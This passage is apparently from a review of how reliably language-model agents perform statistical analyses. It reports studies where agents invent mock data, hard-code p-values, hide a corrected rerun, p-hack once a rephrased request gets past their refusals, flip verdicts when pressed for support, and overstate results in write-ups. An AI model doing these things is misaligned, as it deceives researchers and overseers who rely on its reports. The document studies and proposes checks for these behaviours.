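A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, based on the probability of each option. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model should always choose the most probable option, so one might expect repeated runs to produce identical output.

In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) tested whether repeated runs agree, using six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models had to combine files of government appointments from a Canadian province, calculate how often officials were reappointed, and fit a regression. Cui and Alexander used up to four temperatures and two prompt styles, and ran each combination ten times, for 480 attempts in total.

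Results differed between runs with identical settings, even at temperature zero. The regression slopes varied in size and sign. Most runs found no significant relationship, as did a human analysis of the same data, but a few would have led a reader to the opposite conclusion.

The estimates fell into clusters, which suggests that a few early decisions produced most of the differences. Some scripts left out files or read the years differently. Others broke ties differently when sorting the records, which changed whose appointment counted as first. None of these decisions would normally appear in a summary of the results.

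Cui and Alexander conclude that a single analysis by a language model is "insufficient", and recommend repeated runs with models from at least two companies. The evidence comes from one dataset, and the models wrote their code without seeing its output. An agent that could revise its code would have fixed the crashes, but probably not the sorting.

Lowering the temperature can also make results worse. When Stoffl and colleagues reduced it from 0.2 to zero in the local version of VERITAS, the share of correct evidence labels fell from 63.4% to 58.5%, with nearly all of the loss on the glioma data. They suggest that difficult hypotheses benefit from some variety in the code. A setting that made every run identical would only fix the agent on one analysis path, which might be a bad one.

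### Why the same error comes back

Repeating an analysis exposes errors that vary between runs, but not errors that a model tends to repeat, such as the wrong inequality that removed the same 184 eyes from run after run in the Moorfields study. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) offers a partial explanation, based on general tool-calling tasks. On a scale where 1 means identical, agents scored 0.87 for repeating the same sequence of steps and 0.69 for repeating the details within them. If agents behave similarly in data analysis, an agent that leaves out a step in one run will probably leave it out in the next.

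Taking the most common verdict from several runs has the same limit, because it makes the agent's more frequent answer even more likely, whether or not that answer is right. If an agent is right in 70% of its runs on a yes-or-no hypothesis, the majority of five runs will be right about 84% of the time, but if it is right in only 30% of its runs, the majority will be right about 16% of the time.

In the VERITAS results for GPT-5.2, taking the majority verdict over ten runs raised accuracy only slightly, from 81.0% for individual verdicts to 81.4%. If the 19% of wrong verdicts had been scattered at random, the majority would have been right for about 97% of hypotheses or more. The errors must therefore be concentrated in hypotheses that the agents got wrong in most runs. Voting improved the evidence labels more, raising accuracy from 70.0% to 76.3%, probably because crashes and badly saved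 files vary more between runs.

### Human teams and different models

Human analysts also disagree, so disagreement between agents does not in itself show that they are worse than people. In the best-known imaging example, *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave the same brain scans to 70 research teams. The scans showed brain activity in 108 people making risky decisions, as *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes. The teams tested nine yes-or-no hypotheses about activity in particular regions. No two teams used the same workflow, and their conclusions varied considerably.

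Agents may disagree in a different pattern from humans. Rewolinski and colleagues compared agents with 29 human teams on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Humans and agents answered yes at similar rates, in 76% and 86% of their analyses. But the human conclusions varied widely in strength, while the agents' fell into two tight clusters, a moderate yes and a weak no.

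Different language models can also tend to choose different methods. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) gave the same stock-market data to 150 agents, 100 running Claude Sonnet and 50 running Claude Opus. To measure how efficient the market was, 87% of the Sonnet agents chose one family of measures and every Opus agent chose another. A researcher who ran only Opus would have seen all 50 agents agree and might have wrongly concluded that analysts generally agree on that method.

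In that study, a single choice explained up to 95% of the variation in results between agents. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6% a year. This kind of disagreement is easy to resolve once someone notices it, because the two groups measured different things.

### Do agents narrow the range of methods?

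If many researchers use the same few models, their analyses could become more alike, and agreement between them would be weaker evidence. Alizadeh and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Code and Codex 20 runs each on the immigration question, which 73 human teams had already studied with the same survey data. They compared the agents with 20 randomly chosen teams from that group.

Claude Code fitted about 53 regressions per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 per human team. Alizadeh and colleagues then coded 174 possible choices for each regression, such as which countries to include, and calculated how similar any two regressions were. The measure is the number of choices that both made, divided by the number that at least one of them made:

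| Regressions compared | Median similarity |
|---|---|
| Two by human teams | about 0.45 |
| Two by Claude Code | about 0.45 |
| Two by Codex | 0.70 |
| One by Claude Code, one by Codex | 0.55 |
| One by a human team, one by Codex | 0.45 |
| One by a human team, one by Claude Code | 0.38 |

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agents did not converge on a single strategy and that Codex matched human diversity. Codex did match the humans in the number of regressions, but its regressions were much more alike than the human ones. The two agents' regressions also resembled each other more than two human regressions did, even though different companies made the models. Agreement between Claude Code and Codex is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two human teams.

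Both agents rarely included Eastern European countries, while a quarter of the human teams did. Claude Code's main regression usually included both the number of immigrants already in a country and the number arriving, but none of the 342 human regressions included both. The agents' estimates were still close to the human ones on most outcomes.

*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) reports a similar result for a wider set of studies. The range of estimates from repeated language-model analyses broadly followed the range from human reanalyses of the same study.

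### Telling the agent what to believe

An agent's instructions can also change its results. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the red-card data, a randomised trial of AI coding tools and a US election survey. Every agent had to estimate the same quantity, so they could not disagree just by measuring different things. An AI auditor read the full transcript of each run and accepted 67% as compliant, rejecting runs for problems such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity. Estimates from the accepted analyses of the election survey still ranged from negative to positive.

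Bertran and colleagues also gave each agent one of five personas. The most sceptical persona described the hypothesis as implausible, and the one at the opposite extreme encouraged the agent to search for a supporting result. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher with the second persona than with the first, by 34 percentage points on the election survey and 66 on the coding trial.

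These figures mostly measure how often agents comply with an explicit request for a particular result, which is a separate problem from ordinary variation. Describing the hypothesis as plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs with the two personas that asked for support, compared with 21% to 23% for the other three. These rejections narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

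Bertran and colleagues also gave the agents the documented method of one human team from the red-card study, and the estimates clustered around that team's result. A detailed analysis plan can thus remove much of the variation if the agent follows it.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (July 2026) found in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* that a stated belief can be enough to change an agent's results. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, analysed the immigration survey as a scientist who favoured either tougher or looser immigration laws. No agent was told to reach a particular result. Each fitted ten regressions in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. The average gap between the two personas' reported effects was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained after the immigration figures were shuffled between countries and years,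 so the original gap can't have come only from a real effect in the data.

Alizadeh and colleagues tried a similar prompt on the same survey and found no shift in the average estimates, possibly because their design differed. In the study by Miao, Pritchard and Zou, the two personas got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap grew as the agents saw their results and decided what to try next, and again when they picked one regression to report. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over all of an agent's regressions, which removes that last step. They also used a newer Claude model and compared the belief prompt with a neutral one rather than its opposite. A user who wants to limit this drift could set in advance the number of attempts and the rule for choosing between them.

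### The m-value

Miao, Pritchard and Zou propose the m-value, short for "multiverse value", which measures how unusual a reported result is among the results that other reasonable analyses would have given. A multiverse here is the set of all defensible analyses of one question.

Let D be the dataset and A an analysis path, meaning a complete set of choices from raw data to conclusion. Running path A on the data gives a result T(D, A), such as the test statistic z. Let Π be a probability distribution over the acceptable paths, which describes how likely an analyst is to take each one. For a reported result t₀,

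m(t₀; Π) = 2 × min{ Pr[T(D, A) ≤ t₀], Pr[T(D, A) ≥ t₀] }, with A drawn from Π

The m-value is based on how the result would vary across different analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value is based on how it would vary across different data under the same analysis. If the reported analysis is a random draw from Π, and T varies continuously, the m-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so only 5% of such reports would have an m-value below 0.05.

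Nobody knows Π, so Miao, Pritchard and Zou estimate it with agents, a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap:

1. A language model writes personas for, against and neutral towards the hypothesis.
2. Each persona runs 20 times, and the software logs all 100 regressions from every run, including those the agent would have discarded.
3. An AI reviewer removes regressions with major errors.
4. The share of remaining results on each side of t₀ replaces the two probabilities in the formula.

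For the immigration question, this left 4,392 of about 6,000 regressions and cost about $100.

Here is an invented imaging example. A paper reports that smokers have a smaller hippocampus, with z = −2.4 and p = 0.016. Agents then analyse the same scans and records in 200 acceptable ways, and three of the results are −2.4 or lower. The m-value is

2 × min(3/200, 197/200) = 0.03

The result is statistically significant but depends on an unusual choice of analysis. If 90 of the 200 results had been −2.4 or lower, the m-value would be 0.90 and the paper's result would be typical.

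An m-value of 0.03 means that 1.5% of the analyses went at least that far in the same direction, because the formula doubles the smaller share. This m-value is also imprecise, with a standard error of 2 × √(0.015 × 0.985/200), or about 0.017, if it comes from 200 independent analyses. Analyses from the same run are not independent, because each round builds on the last, so Miao, Pritchard and Zou resample whole runs to calculate the uncertainty.

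On the immigration data, the middle 95% of the agents' z statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, which includes significant results in both directions. The middle 95% of their effect sizes covered a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of method added more uncertainty here than the sampling of people did.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by human researchers. They found that 13.5% were below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random draws. They interpreted the excess as a sign of selective reporting, but it could also arise because people choose from a different set of methods than agents do. About 20% of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents never tried. Using the same survey, Alizadeh and colleagues found no agent regression that matched a human one on every choice.

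The estimate of Π also depends on the prompt. Some of the spread comes from its instructions to vary seven kinds of choice in every round and not to settle on one method early. Rebuilding the distribution with GPT-5.4 gave very similar m-values (rank correlation 0.93), but those agents followed the same design. An m-value is meaningful only together with the agents, prompts and review rules that produced it.

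### Counting analyses or choosing between them

The main objection to all these methods is that a set of analyses includes both good and bad choices, and counting the analyses doesn't show which are right. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* notes that a multiverse analysis assumes every pipeline in it is correct. That assumption is often false. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, trace part of the disagreement between human teams to three avoidable pitfalls.

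In the smoking example, counting can favour a faulty analysis. Suppose the smokers are older than the non-smokers, and 190 of the 200 analyses fail to adjust for age. Those 190 give z statistics between −6 and −3, and the ten that do adjust give values around −0.5. A researcher who adjusts correctly and reports −0.5 might find only five of the 200 results at or above it, for an m-value of 0.05. A researcher who ignores age and reports −4.5 could get an m-value near 1, so the faulty analysis would look typical and the sound one unusual. A reviewer who noticed the missing adjustment would prevent this, but that relies on the reviewer's judgement rather than on the count.

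Competent analyses may still answer different questions. The unadjusted and grade-adjusted analyses of the IDH hypothesis do, for example, so an average of their results would answer neither question.

In the blog post *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, which discusses a paper she wrote with Julia Rohrer and Andrew Gelman, Jessica Hullman argues that how often a result appears does not necessarily indicate whether it is correct. She also warns against using a multiverse to put off hard decisions. But she defends using one to show that a result depends on a choice the original analysts never discussed, so that people can argue about that choice directly. In the stock-market study, for example, the difference between dollars and shares mattered, not how many agents picked each.

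Another reply is to be stricter about which analyses belong together. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) cites a warning by Del Giudice and Gangestad that a multiverse without such limits can become an analytic "black hole", and a proposal by Heyman and colleagues to have independent raters judge which paths are equivalent. The ForkSCOPE software reads the code and reports from many runs and groups the runs by their analytic choices, including choices that appear only in the code. A person then decides which options are acceptable without seeing how each would change the result, so they can't pick the one that gives the answer they prefer.

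This is a good answer to the objection when at least one of the runs contains the right analysis, which may not be the case. *When AI Analysts Disagree* found that the agents never proposed some of the choices human researchers had proposed. In the IDH case, the five GPT-5.2 runs showed almost no disagreement about adjusting for grade, and comparing them would have given no sign that the hypothesis called for the unadjusted comparison.

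## Fabricated data, undisclosed reruns and pressure for a result

Comparing repeated runs is useful only if each report accurately describes what the agent did. An agent might report measuring 60 hearts when its script made up the volumes. As defined earlier, an analysis is dishonest when its report doesn't match what happened, whatever the reason. Invented volumes mislead a reader equally whether the agent meant to deceive or left test code in the script by mistake.

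Some suspicious-looking code is harmless by this definition. Programmers often generate artificial patients to test a script, and an agent that does this and discloses it is honest. An agent can also report a wrong number honestly. The figure of 5,794 eyes in the Moorfields summaries was wrong, but it was what the faulty scripts had produced.

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) similarly distinguishes an analyst's intelligence from its integrity. It treats choosing a poor method as a failure of intelligence, and p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives a p-value below 0.05) as a failure of integrity. Better models should choose better methods, but they won't necessarily report accurately or resist a user who wants a particular answer.

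### Warning signs in VERITAS runs

Stoffl and colleagues measured how often three warning signs appeared in their imaging runs. One is a "yes" verdict with a non-significant or missing p-value. Another is code that generates mock or random data in place of real measurements. They call the last one "literal p-value assignment". The table compares VERITAS with two of the single-model baselines:

| System | "Yes" without a significant p-value | Invented data in the code | "Literal p" |
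|---|---|---|---|
| VERITAS, GPT-5.2 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 15.0% |
| One script, GPT-5.2 | 11.0% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| Up to three rounds, GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| VERITAS, local models | 2.7% | 10.9% | 2.4% |
| One script, GPT-OSS-20B | 8.7% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Up to three rounds, GPT-OSS-20B | 1.5% | 0.2% | 12.2% |

A "yes" verdict without a significant p-value is the easiest of these to catch, because an ordinary program can compare the verdict with the saved results. It was common only in the baselines that wrote a single script. In VERITAS and the three-round baseline, the model reads the results before it answers, which probably explains most of the difference.

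VERITAS had the highest rate of invented data with both sets of models, even though its instructions forbid mock data and tell the Critic agent to block it. Stoffl and colleagues say that the scans for invented data penalise VERITAS for attempting the hardest analyses, where the baselines stop early, and that may be part of the reason. The comparison between local systems is also uneven, because Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote the code for VERITAS and GPT-OSS-20B wrote it for the baselines. The gap was smaller when GPT-5.2 wrote the code for all the systems.

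The retry loop may also contribute. VERITAS requires a complete results file before the statistics phase can pass, and an agent that can't load the masks could meet that requirement by making up the volumes.

Suppose the script in the ejection-fraction run can't find the masks, so a fallback line draws 30 random values around 20% for the patients and 30 around 60% for the controls, with standard deviations of 8 and 6. The difference of about 40 points has a standard error of √(8²/30 + 6²/30), or 1.8, which gives a t statistic of about 22. The results file is complete and its numbers are consistent. The evidence label, SUPPORTED, and the verdict, "yes", are both correct for the real patients, so a benchmark that scores only labels and verdicts would count this run as a success.

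### Catching invented data

A code scan searches the script for signs of fabricated data, such as functions that generate random numbers. These functions also have legitimate uses. VERITAS has agents calculate some confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the real patients, and plotting code often shifts points slightly at random so that they don't overlap. Stoffl and colleagues record such uses as warnings and let the run continue.

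A scan for random functions would miss data fabricated without them. An agent could type in a list of plausible volumes, or enter 120 mL for every missing ventricular volume.

When agents may fetch data only through approved functions, a script that reads from anywhere else is easier to spot. The restriction covers only what a script reads, so a Python script could still generate 60 fabricated ejection fractions without opening a file.

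The checks caught many cases with the local models, stopping 8.8% of the runs that entered the statistics phase (about 52 of 591) because of invented data. For GPT-5.2, the evaluation found invented data in 3.6% of cases, but only about 0.6% of the runs in the statistics phase failed for any reason other than a badly structured results file. Unless the two percentages have very different denominators, most of the scripts with invented data must have passed the check during the run.

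The evaluation may have counted early drafts that the agent later replaced, in which case the final results could be sound. Or the check during the run may have missed the problem. The published rates are consistent with both explanations, so they don't show how many GPT-5.2 verdicts relied on invented data.

A tester can also check for fabricated data without having to recognise suspicious code, by emptying the mask database and running the saved script again. A script that needs the masks should stop with an error, and one that still prints a p-value is getting its numbers from somewhere else. This test would expose the fallback line in the example, but it could miss a script that stops when every mask is missing and fills in values when only a few are.

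The tester can catch that by requiring a table of every patient's volumes and having a separate program recalculate them from the masks. For the ejection-fraction run, this means comparing 120 volumes. The same program can check ages, diagnoses and survival times against the original records.

Asking the agent whether it used real data is a weaker check. Stoffl and colleagues cite research showing that a language model's written reasoning may not always reflect how it reached its answer, which is one reason they save the code and outputs.

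### A typed-in p-value or a typed-in threshold

The paper defines the "literal p" column, where the 15.0% for VERITAS with GPT-5.2 looks especially alarming, in two incompatible ways. In the main text, Stoffl and colleagues say that the models "hard-code p-values rather than computing them from data". In the table's caption and the appendix, they instead say that the scan looks for a significance threshold of 0.05 written into the code.

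Writing a p-value directly into a script, as in `p_value = 0.03`, would be misconduct because the reported value is not calculated from the patients' data. Writing in a significance threshold is ordinary programming. A script needs a threshold to label its result significant or non-significant, and VERITAS uses 0.05 throughout, so a line such as `if p_value < 0.05` does what the user would expect.

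According to the more specific definition in the appendix, the scan searches the Python files for a text pattern. If so, most of the 15.0% is probably harmless. Stoffl and colleagues attribute GPT-5.2's high rate to its more numerous and more complex analyses, and longer scripts have more places where a threshold can appear. But the appendix presents this as the most severe of the three signs, which makes sense only for typed-in p-values. Reading the pattern in the released code would settle the question. Until then, the 15.0% should not be cited as a rate of fabrication. A low score isn't reassuring either, because a search for 0.05 would miss a typed-in 0.03.

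Recalculating the p-value from the saved averages, standard deviations and patient counts would expose most p-values that the agent typed in without calculating them. It wouldn't expose invented measurements, because the p-value would be correct for the invented data.

### The rerun missing from the summary

A report can also mislead even when every number in it comes from real data. Wu and colleagues compared the results text of each Moorfields run line by line with its log. These runs used eye-clinic records and no scans. In one Chat run, the script crashed after dividing vision into categories. The agent corrected and reran the script, and the summary gave the new results without mentioning the crash or the correction. The rerun had a concordance of 0.700, compared with 0.749 in the published analysis.

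Agents often rerun a script after a crash, and this is normal. But here the summary came from a corrected script, while the script presented with it is the one that crashed. A colleague who runs that script gets an error message instead of 0.700 and can't tell what the agent changed. The agent might have corrected a misspelt column name, or it might have removed patients.

A clinician who reviewed the run's narrative found only one minor issue, a phrase that came close to claiming that a drug had caused an improvement. Reading the text more carefully would not have revealed the undisclosed rerun. To find one, a reviewer has to match the numbers in the summary to a log, and the log to a particular version of the script.

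This was the only undisclosed rerun that Wu and colleagues reported among 17 completed runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 0.1% to 29%. Otherwise, the agent copied numbers from its logs accurately in nearly all runs, even when the numbers were wrong. In the run that reversed the direction of an effect, the error was in the code and the text matched the logged hazard ratio, so comparing the text with the logs would not have caught it.

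In another run, the agent declared one drug superior to another, contrary to the published study. Wu and colleagues suggest that it either hallucinated a significant result or overinterpreted a real one. If the log contains a significant result, the report matches the analysis, and the error is in the analysis or its interpretation. Otherwise, the agent reported a result that its analysis never produced.

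### When a user asks for significance

In the runs described so far, nobody pressed the agent for a particular answer. In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (February 2026), Asher, Malzahn and colleagues gave the two coding agents four published political-science datasets in which the original studies had found little or no effect, and increased the pressure for a significant result step by step.

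According to a summary by Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, both agents kept their estimates stable under ordinary requests. They refused direct requests for significant results, calling such requests scientific misconduct. But a differently phrased request got past these refusals, and the agents then searched systematically through alternative statistical models. The estimates grew most in studies whose design left many choices open.

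A refusal in one test is therefore weak evidence that an agent won't search for significance, because the agent may have been reacting to how the request was phrased. The number of analyses it ran is better evidence. A log of every regression would show the search even if the report gave only one result. The next step is to work out how likely such a search is to produce a significant result by chance.

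### The same estimates and the opposite verdict

An agent can also satisfy a user without finding better evidence. Alizadeh and colleagues tested this with the immigration survey that 73 human teams had analysed. The hypothesis was that immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) each analysed the survey 20 times with a neutral request and 20 times with an explicit request for results supporting the hypothesis.

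| | Neutral request | Request for support |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis | 18.7% | 26.0% |
| Claude Code: runs that concluded "support" | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex: estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Codex: runs that concluded "support" | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Of the 72 human teams, 8 concluded "support", and the agents did so about as often under the neutral request. Under the other request, Claude Code's verdicts reversed while its estimates changed little. It did change its methods (for example, the share of its models that used ordinary linear regression fell from 60% to 22%), but the new models gave broadly similar results. The small change in Codex's verdicts could easily be chance. Just telling the agents to hold a belief also had little effect on their verdicts in this study.

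Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing decision rules. A decision rule states in advance which results would count as support, such as at least four of six estimates being negative and significant. Claude Code included such a rule in 11 of its 20 plans under the neutral request and in 8 under the request for support. Conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from 10 to 2.

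Their own counts show that this can't be the whole explanation. Under the request for support, 12 plans had no rule and eight had one. Since 18 runs concluded "support", at least six of them must have had a rule. Writing a rule into the plan therefore gave little protection. In some runs the agent chose a looser rule after seeing the results. In one, it decided that 16 of 18 estimates pointing in the predicted direction was enough, and in another it treated a p-value of 0.10 as support.

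A rule works better if the user sets it before the analysis and an ordinary program applies it, as with the VERITAS evidence label. Even such a rule would not flag an agent that tried 50 models and saved only the most favourable one.

Alizadeh and colleagues don't interpret Claude Code's verdicts as intentional manipulation. Whether the reports were honest depends on what they disclosed. A conclusion is accurate if it states that the user asked for supporting results and that these are the most supportive, but without that statement it misleads anyone who hasn't seen the request.

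### Pressure towards doubt

Users can also push an agent to be too critical. Balani and Panda gave a language model short summaries of invented study results and asked it to explain them. The model didn't analyse any data itself. The requests were neutral, asked for honesty, asked for signs of a meaningful effect, or asked for harsh criticism. Each combination of summary and request had 30 responses, for a total of 480. Another language model then judged whether each response had reached the wrong conclusion:

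| What the summary described | Neutral | Honesty | Signs of an effect | Harsh criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| An apparent effect due to a confounder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, in a large enough study | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| No clear effect, in a study that was too small | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

When asked for harsh criticism, the model cast doubt on a real effect in 29 of 30 responses (97%). It left the numbers unchanged but treated the sample size, or the similarity of the results across tasks, as reasons for suspicion. Some of these doubts might be reasonable in a real study, where nobody knows the right answer, so the 97% partly measures how readily the model follows a request for one-sided criticism.

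The explanation for the 100% is more surprising, because most responses erred in the opposite direction from the one the user wanted. When asked for signs of an effect in the small study, they correctly declined to claim one and pointed out the small sample, but then described the result as a credible finding of no effect, which such a small study can't establish. Across all 480 responses, the judge found only five that presented a result more favourably than it deserved.

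These rates need a human check because the judge's scores are hard to reconcile with its instructions. The judge had to apply one flag to responses that reached the wrong conclusion and another to responses that reached the right conclusion in a slanted tone. In each of the two most extreme cells, at least 29 of the 30 responses received both flags. The instructions allowed this, but a response can't reach both the right and the wrong conclusion. Balani and Panda also don't name the model they tested, so readers can't tell whether a newer one would do better.

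The row of zeros for the confounder is less reassuring than it looks, because the summary stated that the effect did not survive a control for response length. An agent analysing an imaging cohort would have to notice by itself that the patients were older than the controls, or that most of them had been scanned on a different machine.

Another agent can also create pressure towards doubt, as the VERITAS Critic did when it joined the planning discussions. A user who wants criticism can ask for it in a separate document and leave the original conclusion unchanged, so that readers can compare the two.

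### Overstated results from newer models

More recent models have also overstated their achievements, though in machine-learning research rather than the analysis of patient data. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training technique that improved a language model as much as a recent human invention they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but both overstated their results in their write-ups. In their summary of the report, Owen and Bye (2026) conclude that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D but will claim that it can.

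Both models are newer than those in VERITAS, the Moorfields runs and the immigration study, so greater ability alone has not removed the problem. The task's goal may have put pressure on the agents, since a modest improvement was not enough to meet it. An imaging agent asked to find a new disease marker would be in a similar position.

Epoch AI could detect the overstatement because it could measure the improvement separately from the write-up. A researcher testing a new imaging hypothesis has no such independent measurement. The closest substitute is reading the saved statistics before the agent's conclusion, then checking whether they fully support it.

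### What is known about imaging agents

Only the VERITAS measures come from agents that analysed scans, and they cover ordinary requests. The evidence on pressure comes from political science, a social survey, invented summaries and machine-learning research. Applying it to imaging is an inference, but there is reason to expect similar behaviour because the same general-purpose models write the code and the conclusions in both settings, and imaging adds choices that a survey doesn't have. In the GM1 gangliosidosis comparison, for example, an agent looking for a particular answer could have got it by changing the program that draws the masks.

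The shuffling test described earlier could provide direct evidence with fairly little effort. A tester could give the agent 40 shuffled versions of the ACDC heart dataset twice, once with a neutral request and once with a request to support the hypothesis. For a directional hypothesis, about one "yes" is expected by chance under either request. If the agent said "yes" to 15 of them under pressure, the tester could check the p-values in the saved files. Non-significant p-values would mean that the pressure had changed only the verdict, as it mostly did with Claude Code on the immigration survey. Significant p-values in most of the 15 would suggest that the agent had searched for a favourable analysis or invented data, and the tester could use the log and the recalculated volumes to determine which.

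## False positives when many analyses are run

An agent can report every result accurately, under no pressure from anyone, and still produce false findings if it tests enough hypotheses. Suppose it tests 20 associations between scan measurements and patient records, and none of them exists in the wider population. Each test has a 5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

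1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

With 100 tests it is over 99%. A better model can't lower these figures, because they don't depend on anyone making a mistake.

Measurements from the same patients are usually correlated, which somewhat lowers the chance of at least one false positive. If every pair of the 20 test statistics has a correlation of 0.5, that chance is about 42%. The average is still one false positive per 20 tests, but false positives tend to occur together. For example, differences between patients and controls in four neighbouring brain regions can look like four confirmations when they mostly reflect one chance difference.

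Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, gives the example of a system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight. If all of them are false, about 100 will still be significant at the 0.05 level. VERITAS applies this threshold to each hypothesis separately, so even with perfect code it would label about 50 of those 100 SUPPORTED, and the rest would point in the wrong direction. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, agents now compute p-values routinely, but there is no comparable procedure for deciding whether those p-values need correcting for the number of tests. The m-value doesn't do this either, since it concerns different analyses of one hypothesis.

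### One cohort, many research groups

A single researcher can count the tests run on a dataset and correct for them, but this is harder when several groups run the tests separately. *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* (Thompson, Wright and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one researcher runs two tests on a dataset and gets p-values of 0.001 and 0.04. A Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, lowering it from 0.05 to 0.025, so only the first result is significant. If two researchers run one test each, neither makes a correction, and both results are published as findings.

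Thompson and colleagues argue that neither a delay between tests nor a change of researcher justifies skipping the correction for multiple tests. Otherwise anyone could avoid it by waiting a month or splitting the tests among colleagues. Agents make splitting the tests very easy, because each new run can start with no record of the earlier ones.

They measured the effect with brain scans from the Human Connectome Project, a large public dataset. They tested 68 cortical thickness values against 182 measures of behaviour, for a total of 12,376 tests. When they corrected for all the tests, two associations were significant. When they treated each behaviour as a separate study and corrected only for its 68 tests, 30 associations were significant with the Bonferroni method and 44 with a less strict method.

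Thompson and colleagues believe the increase reflects false positives, but some of the extra findings may be real. If no associations existed, about nine of the 182 studies would be expected to have at least one significant association after a Bonferroni correction, and 29 did. Chance could still explain part of the excess, because the behaviours are correlated.

Published papers based on NHANES, the US health survey, have the same problem, though they don't involve imaging. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found 28 papers that each linked one factor to depression. When they corrected the 28 p-values together, only 13 remained significant. The p-value for vitamin D rose from 0.032 to 0.153. Even 13 may be too many, because the correction counted only published associations. The latest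 survey has over 700 variables, and Suchak and colleagues say the true number of possible hypotheses can't be determined.

The number of these single-factor papers rose from about four a year between 2014 and 2021 to 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI-assisted writing and analysis contributed. Ide and Nakayama (2026) report in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* that the publishers PLOS and Frontiers have since stopped considering studies based only on NHANES.

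Thompson and colleagues consider a simple rule for shared datasets, in which the second test uses a threshold of 0.05/2, the third 0.05/3 and so on. The hundredth test would need a p-value below 0.0005. Applying the rule requires a count of earlier tests, but no such count exists for ACDC or UCSF-PDGM, because people can download the data and analyse it in private, and tests that find nothing often go unpublished.

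### Limiting the share of false findings

When the number of tests is known, an analyst has to decide which error to control. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive, and so misses many real effects when there are thousands of tests. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of findings that are false:

FDR = expected value of V / max(R, 1)

Here R is the number of findings and V is the number of false findings. The "max" prevents division by zero when there are no findings.

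The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below a chosen level, such as 5%. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the p-value at rank k with (k/m) × 0.05. The analyst then finds the largest rank whose p-value is at or below its threshold and counts every result up to and including that rank as a finding.

Suppose an agent compares the volumes of eight brain regions between patients and controls:

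| Rank | p-value | Threshold | At or below threshold? | Finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00625 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.01875 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.025 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.03125 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.049 | 0.0375 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.04375 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.05 | No | No |

The region at rank 3 misses its own threshold but still counts as a finding because rank 4 passes. Eight tests of false hypotheses would produce about 8 × 0.023 = 0.184 p-values of 0.023 or less, which is 4.6% of the four findings. There would be six findings without correction and only one with Bonferroni.

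The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version, which Suchak and colleagues used, allows any correlation but divides each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For eight tests the divisor is about 2.7, and only the first region would still pass its threshold.

Both versions need all the p-values at once, including any the agent doesn't report. An agent that tests hypotheses one after another for weeks needs a method that can be applied to each p-value as it arrives. Sargsyan built a system around one such method, LORD, which treats the error rate as a budget. Each test uses some of the budget, and each finding restores some. In Sargsyan's example, the threshold for the first hypothesis is 0.00027, and a later p-value of 0.048 is not significant because the threshold for that test is 0.00247. The program that runs the tests also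 updates the budget, so every test an agent runs through it counts against the budget.

In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, the system kept the false discovery rate near 1%, compared with 41% when every test used a significance threshold of 0.05. The system's low thresholds make real effects harder to detect, and the budget covers only tests run through this program, which excludes earlier analyses of the same scans by other groups.

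### E-values and POPPER
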